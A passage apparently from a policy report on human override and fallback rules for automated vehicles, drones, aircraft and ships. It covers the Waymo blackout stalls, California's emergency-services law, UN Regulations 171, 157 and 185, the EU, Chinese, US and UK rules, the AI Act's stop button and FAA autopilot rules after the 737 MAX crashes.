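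According to Waymo's filing, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Waymo began calling some back at about 3 p.m. because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking its cars or calling them back.

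Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under California's reporting rules as needing outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo had to send people to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

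Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars at a hearing in early January, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the number three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

The public figures do not fully explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, mostly without waiting long. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation, 70 people could have answered them all in 50 minutes at 30 seconds per request. Either the requests came in a short burst, each one took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 people were available.

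The order in which staff answer stalled robotaxis can matter as much as how quickly they answer. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free certain cars first. Answering the fifth car in a line does not help while the first is still waiting for an answer, and a system that treats each car as a separate case will not account for this.

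Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a whole region as having a blackout. A Waymo manager said that cars in such a region need not contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company told the city that it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

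Removing the requests is the most effective remedy in the queue table, but it also removes a check. If the cars misjudge a certain kind of dark junction, the whole fleet may now make the same mistake without a person seeing it. The 7,000 crossings are only partly reassuring, because the figure leaves out any failed attempts and people confirmed some of the crossings.

### Police, firefighters and recovery crews

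The blackout came six months before a California law on driverless cars and emergency services took effect on 1 July 2026. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires companies to run a dedicated telephone line and answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets an official beside it reach a remote human within 30 seconds. The remote human must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

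Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must then issue the order to its fleet within two minutes, but that deadline doesn't cover clearing the area, which can take longer. A car 500 metres inside the boundary and moving at 20 km/h needs another 90 seconds to leave, and a stalled car can't leave at all. A company whose cars violate a closure may face permit restrictions or a suspension, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

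A false closure message could empty a district of robotaxis, so companies need to check who sent it. After an official asks to begin sending messages, the law gives companies 30 business days to supply the necessary information, which leaves them some time to set up this check.

The law requires the person answering the telephone to be aware of the situation of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads", which nobody could literally do for 3,000 cars. The department's rules are less strict on this point and require awareness only of the vehicle in question.

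The 30-second limit also helps mainly on ordinary days unless companies staff the emergency hotline separately. During the blackout, the surge in requests from cars delayed answers on Waymo's hotline too, and SFCTA reports that one response took almost an hour. A company that moves hotline staff to help with a surge will miss the limit when emergency services most need a quick answer.

The law does not require every car to have an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, but if a car has one, the company must give police and firefighters access and training. If the car has a conventional steering wheel, a firefighter can drive it away, as San Francisco's emergency crews did at least twice during the blackout. If it has no local controls, the firefighter has to rely on someone working remotely or a tow truck.

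California also requires each company to publish a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to approach the car, switch off automated driving and confirm that it is off, disconnect the electricity, tow the car, and free passengers, including where rescuers can safely cut into the car. Recovery crews in particular need to confirm that automated driving is off, because a car that seems to be off could start moving while someone is attaching a cable. Remote staff must not move a car during a traffic stop unless an officer tells them to.

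Within days of the law taking effect, NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, announced that it had documented driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA called the inability to detect and handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that they were rare "edge cases", and told the companies to focus on fixing the problem immediately. It described the letter as a call to action and said it would schedule meetings with them.

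Senator Edward J. Markey wants binding federal rules for remote staff. In a letter to NHTSA, he called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on them (Markey, 2026). His office announced forthcoming legislation on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Drones that lose their link

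A drone in flight cannot park and wait for instructions as a car can, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do if the radio link to its operator fails. The fallback usually starts after a few seconds without a valid signal. Many small drones then hover briefly in case the link returns, climb to a preset height, fly back to their take-off point and land. Others land where they are, which makes sense over an empty field but not over a road.

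A drone's automatic return relies on what the operator set up before the flight. If the preset height is 40 metres and a 50-metre crane stands on the way back, the drone may hit it. If the operator took off from a boat that has since moved, the drone may return to open water. The battery also has to last. A drone 2 km away that flies at 10 m/s gets back in 200 seconds in still air, but a headwind of 6 m/s cuts its ground speed to 4 m/s, and the return takes 500 seconds. A drone with five minutes of charge left would not get back against that wind. Software that estimates the wind can start the return earlier or choose a nearer landing place.

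Large drones that share airspace with airliners may also switch their transponder, which identifies the aircraft to radar, to a code that signals a lost link. They then follow a route agreed beforehand, so air traffic controllers can predict their path and keep other aircraft clear. When the link returns, the operator can usually cancel the procedure. It is safer for the drone to continue the procedure until it receives a deliberate command to stop, because a weak link may come and go, and the drone would otherwise keep turning back and forth.

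### Emergency autoland

Some light aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland, the first certified system of this kind, takes full control when someone activates it, or automatically if the pilot stops responding, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025). A passenger can start it with a guarded button in the cabin. The system then picks a runway based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. It announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Meanwhile, screens show passengers what is happening and how to get out.

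A pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot's disconnect button on the control wheel. Cancelling has to be this easy because a passenger might start the system by mistake while the pilot is well. But a passenger who grabs the control wheel in a panic might press the same button, so the screens also have to show what not to touch.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland engaged automatically. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious but chose to leave the system on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and nobody was hurt.

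Early accounts gave a different impression. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, which could suggest that the pilot had passed out. Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft's operator praised the pilots' "exceptional judgment". The landing is good evidence that Autoland can handle a real flight from activation to touchdown, but it provides less evidence about what would happen with only frightened passengers on board, because two pilots were there to step in.

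Loss of cabin pressure also makes it harder to judge whether the pilot should be allowed to cancel. A pilot short of oxygen often feels fine while thinking badly, and may switch off the system that is about to save the aircraft. In the break-even rule, *h* falls and *f* rises without the pilot noticing. At high altitude, the software could require a simple task, such as entering a short code, before it accepts a cancellation. But this would delay a healthy pilot who has just seen another aircraft ahead.

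## Meeting the rules for road vehicles

Like the designers of Autoland, regulators must choose whether a person's command takes effect immediately or only after the system has checked that the person is fit to give it. The rules for road vehicles mostly base this on what the person was doing beforehand. Commands from a driver who is supervising the car take effect immediately, while those from a fallback user, who may have been watching a film, must first pass some checks. On a driverless shuttle, the operator may only be able to request a stop.

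Many of these rules work through type approval, in which an authority checks a new model before the manufacturer may sell it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals, so a figure agreed in Geneva can determine how hard a driver in Lisbon or Tokyo has to pull on the wheel.

### Driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 has covered driver assistance systems since September 2024. Its definition of an override includes the use of any driving control, and paragraph 5.1.4 requires manufacturers to give the driver a safe way to override the system or switch it off "at any time".

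UNECE explains that the regulation uses "shall" for what a system must always do and "shall aim to" for what circumstances may sometimes prevent. The system "shall" provide an override, but it "shall aim to" avoid a detected collision. The override requirement is therefore stricter, which fits a system whose driver stays responsible throughout.

Under paragraph 5.5.3.4, the system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control stops and must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input overrides the speed control, which resumes by itself afterwards. The driver can also override the automatic steering by turning the wheel, which must not take more than 50 N of force, although the system may allow small corrections, such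 as steering around a pothole.

Treating the two pedals differently is sensible. A driver who brakes has often seen something the system missed, so it would be dangerous for the car to speed up again by itself, whereas one who accelerates may only want to get past a lorry. But the rule permits the arrangement in the Key Largo crash, where George McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode the speed control while the car kept steering.

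Regulation 171 bars the system from assisting above the country's highest speed limit. If the driver accelerates past that limit, cutting the automatic steering immediately could leave nobody steering, so manufacturers have to keep the car controllable, for example by leaving the automatic steering on while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

An override does little good if the system can cause harm before the driver reacts. The regulation therefore requires the system's own actions, including those caused by failures, to stay controllable, and it limits how sharply the system may steer in normal operation. In a car, sideways acceleration may normally reach 3 m/s² and build up at no more than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. If the system steers the wrong way within those limits, the car moves about 0.8 metres sideways in the first second, which is all the room a 1.9-metre-wide car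 has on each side in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. After 1.5 seconds, it has moved about 2.2 metres and is well into the next lane. The limits thus give a supervising driver roughly one second to respond, which is rarely enough unless the driver is watching the road with both hands on the wheel.

For this reason, much of the regulation is about keeping the driver attentive. The system has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table shows the latest permitted times at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from the moment the driver lets go or looks away.

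| Lapse | First request | Stronger request | Order to take direct control | Automatic stop begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | – | 25 s |
| Hands off, but eyes confirmed on the road | 10 s | 20 s | – | 30 s |
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s |

The longest permitted sequence of warnings lets a car with no attentive driver travel for 18 seconds before it begins to stop, which is 500 metres at 100 km/h. Manufacturers may shorten this by starting the warnings sooner or skipping stages.

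A driver can also reset the count by glancing at the road, since the system may treat a look of only 0.2 seconds as renewed attention. Someone who looked up that briefly every five seconds would be watching the road about 4% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy against repeated short glances, such as demanding a longer look, but sets no figure for it.

The automatic stop uses a separate risk mitigation function, which UN Regulation 79 on steering covers. If the assistance system can propose or start lane changes itself, this function must also be able to change lanes on a motorway, so that the car can reach a slower lane or the hard shoulder where that is safe. If the assistance system cannot propose or start lane changes, the function may stop the car in its own lane.

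Manufacturers must also lock out drivers who persistently fail to pay attention, at the latest after a second automatic stop. The lockout lasts until the driver next starts the car. This would make it somewhat harder to get round a lockout by shifting into Park and back, as McGee did, but a determined driver could still pull over and restart the car.

### Automated driving with a fallback user

By contrast, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, does not require the fallback user to watch the road, so a sudden movement of the wheel could be a mistake. The table compares how the two regulations treat the same input.

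| Input | Driver assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking harder than the system | Stops the speed control until the driver restores it | Takes effect at once and starts a handover request |
| Accelerating | Overrides the speed control, which later resumes | May override the speed control, and starts a handover request |
| Steering | Overrides the steering, at 50 N or less | Overrides the steering once force and duration pass a threshold |
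| Off switch | Works at any time | Needs a deliberate action, with the driver in control of the steering |

Under Regulation 157, a press on either pedal must pass a threshold before it starts a handover request, so that a shifting foot does not trigger one. If the driver overrides the system with the steering wheel or either pedal while holding the wheel, automated driving ends. The off switch must also guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double or long press.

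The regulation also lets the system weaken or suppress the driver's input, but only if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. For example, a fallback user startled by a handover request might wrench the wheel towards a car alongside. If the system has been tracking that car for minutes, overruling the user is probably safer. However, a system that wrongly detects a car alongside could block a driver who is steering away from a real obstacle. The override paragraphs of Regulation 171 contain no such exception.

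The ten-second wait before a minimal risk manoeuvre is a minimum for the car, and the driver may take over sooner. Besides the exception for severe failures, two provisions change how the wait works in practice:

- For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point even if nobody responds.
- If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself, whether or not a handover is under way.

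The braking limit of 4 m/s² gives following traffic time to react when a car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre because its driver hasn't responded. The limit doesn't apply to emergency manoeuvres, which may use the full power of the brakes when a collision is imminent. Under the regulation, a collision counts as imminent if braking at 5 m/s² would not prevent it. At 130 km/h, that means a stationary obstacle, such as a stopped lorry, less than about 130 metres ahead.

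A fallback user may look away from the road but must stay awake. The system must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the user and, within 15 seconds, issues a handover request. If the user fell asleep just after giving the last sign, the car could keep driving for about 55 seconds, or roughly two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. Regulation 171 allows 18 seconds for a driver who looks away. The longer period is defensible only because the automated driving system is driving the car in the meantime.

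Ten seconds would have been enough for most participants in the takeover experiments to make a first input, but not for the slowest. The rule requires the car to stop if the driver responds too slowly, so safety then depends on how the car stops.

### The new global rules

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted two nearly identical sets of rules for automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that the rules fall under two treaties with overlapping membership. UN Regulation 185 is part of a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is part of a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition.

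Neither text immediately gave manufacturers an approval they could use. News reports differed on timing, and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected entry into force in about a month. However, the United Nations treaty notice for Regulation 185 (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. Since the June vote was unanimous among those taking part, Regulation 185 will very probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no such date because each country must first adopt it into its own law.

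Both texts cover much more than lane keeping but specify less. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. An automated system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom to design the handover than under Regulation 157, but they must justify their design to an assessor.

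The rules distinguish ADSF-1 features, which need a fallback user, from ADSF-2 features, which do not. AUTOCRYPT writes that an ADSF-1 system must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition if the user is missing or doesn't respond. A robotaxi would use an ADSF-2 feature. So could a private car that lets its owner sleep while it drives on motorways, even though the owner is able to drive.

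A vehicle with either kind of feature may restrict its own controls. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. This differs greatly from Regulation 171, under which the driver's input always has priority. WAM reports that the forum amended about 90 other regulations at the same meeting so that they also fit vehicles without traditional driver controls.

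### What happens when the user asks for control

The hardest part of the new rules concerns a user's request to switch the system off. Under the rules, the system keeps driving until the deactivation procedure ends. A user's request starts that procedure only under certain conditions, and the drafters are already arguing about what those should be.

In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. None is in force. They are useful mainly as a list of what the proposers consider unclear or missing in the adopted text.

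| Situation | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| A user asks for control of an ADSF-2 vehicle | The system begins the procedure only if it judges the user available to drive |
| The system has to decide whether the user is ready | The user must be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant areas and respond appropriately |
| Control is passing to the user | The system reduces its own action gradually, and may increase it again if the vehicle's response becomes unsafe |
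| The user isn't ready when the time runs out | The system ends the procedure and goes to a mitigated risk condition, or simply carries on driving if the user had made the request |
| An ADSF-1 system has too little time for a handover | It goes straight to a mitigated risk condition |
| The procedure begins while a film is playing | The vehicle stops the film |

The first proposal addresses an ambiguity in the adopted wording, which the proposers say could be read to mean that the system must begin handing over control whenever a user asks. That would be a poor rule when the user has just woken up in a vehicle travelling at 120 km/h. Under the proposal, the system would have to respond to every request but could refuse it.

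Letting the system increase its control again is more contentious. It would help in a case like the Xiaomi SU7 crash, where the driver took over with no time to steer well. It could do harm when the driver swerves around something the system has not detected, because the system would classify the swerve as an unsafe response. The proposal leaves the choice to the manufacturer, who would have to show that the system can distinguish the two situations. Experience with thresholds for steering force suggests this will be difficult.

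The last proposal in the table would bring the new rules level with Regulation 157, which already requires this.

### Where the vehicle may stop

The new rules set out when a vehicle must fall back to a mitigated risk condition. They do not prescribe how it gets there or where it ends up, according to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The guidance lists possible outcomes as stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

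This flexibility lets a vehicle satisfy the definition while blocking a lane, although other requirements limit this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal by SAE to correct the impression that ADSF-2 vehicles could meet a lower standard than vehicles with a fallback user. SAE wrote that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules when they leave their operational design domain.

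GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters agreed in July to look later at cases where a vehicle stops successfully, another vehicle then runs into it, and the chosen stopping place may have contributed to the collision. Until they do, a company's count of failed fallbacks might leave out some of the stops that matter most to other road users.

Draft guidance on the new rules, published in the spring and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also says the system must have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road-safety officials. An ADSF-1 vehicle may pass this task to its fallback user. Manufacturers may also rely on remote staff or let the official drive the vehicle. California's law on emergency services is much more specific and sets 30-second limits for reaching a human.

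The rules on remote help are largely unfinished. In October, the United Kingdom suggested sorting such help into four categories: switching features off remotely, managing a fleet, assisting a vehicle and driving it. The British paper raises the possibility of new requirements for vehicles whose expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. The group that will draft the next round of amendments first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver them.

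### Fully automated vehicles in the European Union

The European Union acted before the UN with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which has allowed the approval of fully automated vehicles, within limits, since 2022. The regulation applies to vehicles that work in a defined area, travel between fixed hubs or park themselves. Its preamble, on EUR-Lex, exempts these vehicles from the EU's requirement to monitor whether a driver is available, because they do not depend on a driver while they are driving themselves.

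Shuttle operators, whether on board or remote, may request a stop but may not drive. An operator can therefore leave a shuttle in a bad spot by mistake but cannot steer it into anything.

Some vehicles have a driver's seat and can be driven manually or run fully automated. The EU calls these dual-mode vehicles and allows them to switch between the two modes only at a standstill. This removes the problem of takeover time, because the driver can look around before setting off and doesn't have to understand a moving traffic situation within ten seconds. However, stopping to switch modes is easy in a car park but unattractive on a motorway.

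In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space by itself after the driver gets out. The rules make it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

A valet-parking car may drive at up to 30 km/h, or more slowly if the car park is cramped. Braking at 4 m/s², it can stop from 30 km/h within about 9 metres. In ordinary operation, people can switch the system on or off only in a parking space or a designated handover area. Once the system is off, the car's controls must be ready for manual driving, with no continuous assistance running. This clear separation between automated and manual driving should make mode confusion much less likely.

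The new rules require two override tests. In the first, someone outside the moving car overrides it, and the car must afterwards be able to leave the minimal risk condition. In the second, someone inside the car uses its driving controls, and the car then follows the strategy its manufacturer has declared. The European Commission therefore makes manufacturers plan for a passenger who grabs the wheel, but does not require the car to give that passenger control. A manufacturer could declare that the car stops, or perhaps that it ignores the wheel.

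The car must also go directly to a minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. But a brief position error that makes the car seem to have left the car park does not count as a reason to stop. This distinction is sensible, provided that the car can confirm where it is, because an error in estimated position helped to cause an unnecessary manoeuvre in the Cruise crash.

### China's mandatory standards

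China helped lead the UN work and is turning the result into binding national standards. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry planned to build on Global Technical Regulation 26 with more detailed technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems, as well as stronger requirements for training and informing users. China's standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027.

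Press reports have described China's deactivation requirement as a "mandatory override", but deactivation ends automated driving, while an override can leave it running, as when a driver brakes briefly. Requiring a way to switch the system off also doesn't imply that every touch of the wheel must take effect immediately. Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to provide several ways to intervene, but sets conditions on when most of them take effect. The phrase "mandatory override" is therefore not evidence that China has rejected such conditions, or that every driverless vehicle there will need a steering wheel.

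Driver assistance (level 2) falls under a separate mandatory standard, which the ministry published in draft in September 2025. The draft requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and that the driver is watching the road. This standard may matter more for safety in the next few years than the rules for levels 3 and 4, because far more people drive level 2 cars. The Xiaomi SU7 that crashed in Anhui was a level 2 car, so the rules for levels 3 and 4 would not have applied to it.

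### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States voted for Global Technical Regulation 26, but the vote did not change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating all or part of an adopted regulation into its national rules, or to explain in writing why it can't. In January, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft would conflict with existing federal standards.

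US federal standards affect overrides mostly by accident. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard specifies how a person must be able to overrule an automated driving system. But the standards assume a human driver. For example, the brake standard for passenger cars requires a foot control for the main brakes, so a robotaxi's manufacturer must fit a pedal or obtain an exemption, even though the passengers don't need one.

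NHTSA has been removing such assumptions one at a time. In 2022, it changed its crash-protection standards so that vehicles without manual controls could meet them. In September 2025, it announced plans to revise standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and lights. Proposals to drop manual steering and brake controls from driverless cars had not become final rules by July 2026. A change limited to such cars would not affect the brake pedal in a private car.

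NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on remote assistance, emergency crews and the interface between humans and machines, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until the end of July 2027, so the update is unlikely to produce binding federal rules on remote staff soon.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if no individual is controlling it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A company therefore can't claim that its system is legally self-driving while relying on the driver to catch its mistakes.

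The Act distinguishes vehicles with a "user-in-charge", who is much like a fallback user, from those without one. While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. The vehicle can issue a transition demand, the Act's term for a handover request. It must then give the user enough time to prepare to take control, and keep driving safely and legally during that time. If the user has not taken control by the end of that period, the user loses this immunity, but the vehicle must still deal with the situation safely. A vehicle without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator.

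This gives the fallback user a strong reason to respond, but criminal law won't influence someone who is asleep or ill. The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but it depends on detailed secondary rules. In June 2025, the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### The AI Act's "stop button"

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

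Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, doesn't apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older safety laws from most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14. These laws include the EU's type-approval laws for motor vehicles, its rules on marine equipment and its aviation law as far as it concerns drones. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future detailed rules under the older laws. It could therefore require a stop control in a later vehicle regulation, but a manufacturer seeking approval today has to meet the current vehicle rules.

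The Act gives the Commission a similar instruction about future aviation rules for crewed aircraft. For ships, the law on the list covers equipment installed on board, not the ship as a whole. An AI system on a ship does not become subject to Article 14 merely because it steers. Article 14 can apply to AI outside the vehicle, such as a safety component used to manage road traffic, which the Act lists separately as high-risk.

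The exemption makes sense for anything that moves. Article 14 itself requires a halt "in a safe state", and the vehicle rules set out at length what that means.

### Who must be able to intervene

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who can intervene | How | If nobody does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 171 | Supervising driver | Brakes, accelerator, steering or off switch, at any time | Warnings, then an automatic stop | In force |
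| UN Regulation 157 | Fallback user | The same controls, filtered against accidents | Minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, ADSF-1 | Fallback user | Handover after a check that the user is ready | Mitigated risk condition | Regulation 185 expected in force at the end of January 2027; the global regulation needs national law |
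| The same, ADSF-2 | No fallback user required | A user may ask for control if the vehicle can be driven manually | The system continues, or falls back to a mitigated risk condition | As above |
| EU 2022/1426 | Operator, if the safety concept includes one | Requests a stop; manual driving only after a standstill | The vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | In force; valet-parking rules added in March 2026 |
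| China, GB 44721-2026 | User of a level 3 or 4 system | Deactivation | Fallback requirements build on Global Technical Regulation 26 | In force from July 2027 |
| US federal standards | No specific rule for automated driving | Brake standard requires a foot control | No specific rule | Changes for driverless cars under discussion |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | User-in-charge, or a licensed operator if there is none | User takes control before the transition period ends | The vehicle must deal with the situation safely | Full effect planned for the second half of 2027 |
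| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | "Stop" button or similar procedure | Left to other rules | Does not apply directly to road vehicles |

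## Meeting the rules for aircraft and ships

Airliners and ships have been able to steer themselves for about a century, and the rules on taking back control are much older for them than for cars. These rules assume a trained crew on board, but manufacturers now want airliners that one pilot can fly alone for hours, and a new code for autonomous ships lets the captain work from an office ashore.

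### Disconnecting an airliner's autopilot

The main US rule on overriding an airliner's automation is section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the guidance shown to the pilots. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the current version to fix weaknesses in these systems. The current rule applies to new designs and significant changes, so older types can keep flying for decades under earlier rules.

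The current text, in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires a quick way for each pilot to disengage the autopilot and the automatic thrust. The autopilot's disconnect control must be on both control wheels and the automatic thrust's on the thrust levers, so that pilots can reach them without letting go. Under the general safety rule for aircraft systems, the manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the autopilot stayed on after a pilot tried to disengage it. That rule requires failures that could destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours.

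A startled pilot may push or pull the controls before thinking of the disconnect button. Section 25.1329 requires that the autopilot create no potential hazard when this happens. On China Airlines flight 140, the autopilot created a hazard by trimming against the pilot's push. The automatic thrust must also create no potential hazard when pilots move the thrust levers against it, and moving them must not take excessive force. The rule does not specify how to meet these requirements. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1329-1C*, has separate sections on ways to disengage the autopilot other than the button and on pilots' own trim inputs.

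After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a light and a sound that differ from every other warning in the cockpit. When automatic thrust disengages, the pilots need only a caution, a less urgent alert. The difference makes sense because an aircraft whose autopilot has just disconnected may have nobody flying it. The pilots must also be able to see which mode the system is in. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because the system may have changed mode since somebody set the switch.

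Disengaging the autopilot must not disturb the aircraft much. Under normal conditions, the disturbance may cause at most slight extra work for the crew and some discomfort for the passengers. In rare conditions or after a fault, it may injure people but not kill them, and recovering must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The upset that killed a passenger on a Challenger 300 was worse than the rule allows, though that aircraft type was designed before the rule existed.

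### Control failures, stability systems and crew errors

Section 25.1329 would not have stopped MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off. Three other sections matter more for such faults.

Section 25.671 requires an airliner to be able to continue flying and land safely after any single failure in its flight controls, and after any combination of failures that is not extremely improbable. Separate tests apply to jammed controls. Since a revision in 2024, the section has also required an alert when the flight controls enter a mode that makes the aircraft noticeably harder to handle. Airbus aircraft already had such an alert for the change to alternate law.

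Section 25.672 covers stability systems and other automatic systems that an aircraft needs to handle acceptably. The pilots must get a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if they did not know about it. They must also be able to counter a failure initially by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal direction.

The "or" in that requirement lets a manufacturer rely on a switch alone, such as the MAX's cut-out. The switch also only has to work "initially". The MAX's cut-out stopped MCAS but left the Ethiopian crew unable to trim. The section separately requires the aircraft to stay safely controllable after any single failure. Boeing judged that the MAX met that standard, but only by assuming that pilots would react quickly.

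Section 25.1302 deals with crew error. The FAA adopted it in 2013, after Boeing had applied to certify the MAX. The crew must be able to use each control in a way that suits the urgency of the task, and equipment must behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. The section exempts errors of skill in flying by hand. It describes well how an override should work, but "practicable" and "reasonably" leave a lot of room for argument about which errors the equipment must help with.

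### Assumed reactions after the 737 MAX

The danger of a fault often depends on how long the pilots take to respond. Section 25.1329 assumes that a pilot starts to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time" but gives no figure for that period.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours and destroys the aircraft if the crew takes more than ten seconds to respond. If one crew in 100 is that slow, the fault destroys an aircraft once in a billion flight hours, which just meets the usual standard. If one crew in ten is that slow, the rate of loss is ten times too high. A manufacturer who assumes every crew responds within four seconds would conclude that the fault never destroys an aircraft.

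In December 2020, Congress responded to the MAX crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner, and submit the data and assumptions behind each assessment. Manufacturers must also disclose the details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. MCAS was such a system, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

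The FAA's 2024 revision of its system safety rules makes safety assessments more consistent between flight controls and other systems, and sets stricter limits on faults that can stay hidden until a second fault occurs. It doesn't set a standard reaction time for crews. A single number would probably be a mistake, because a crew climbing away from a runway with several alarms sounding faces very different conditions from one in a quiet cruise. But without a number, the reform depends on FAA staff being willing to challenge convenient assumptions about reaction time. The disclosure duty may be the more useful change, because people can't question assumptions about a system they don't know exists.

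### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

An airliner's second pilot is also a fallback who can notice the first pilot's mistakes and take over if that pilot collapses. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, which would allow airlines to make long flights with two pilots instead of three or four.

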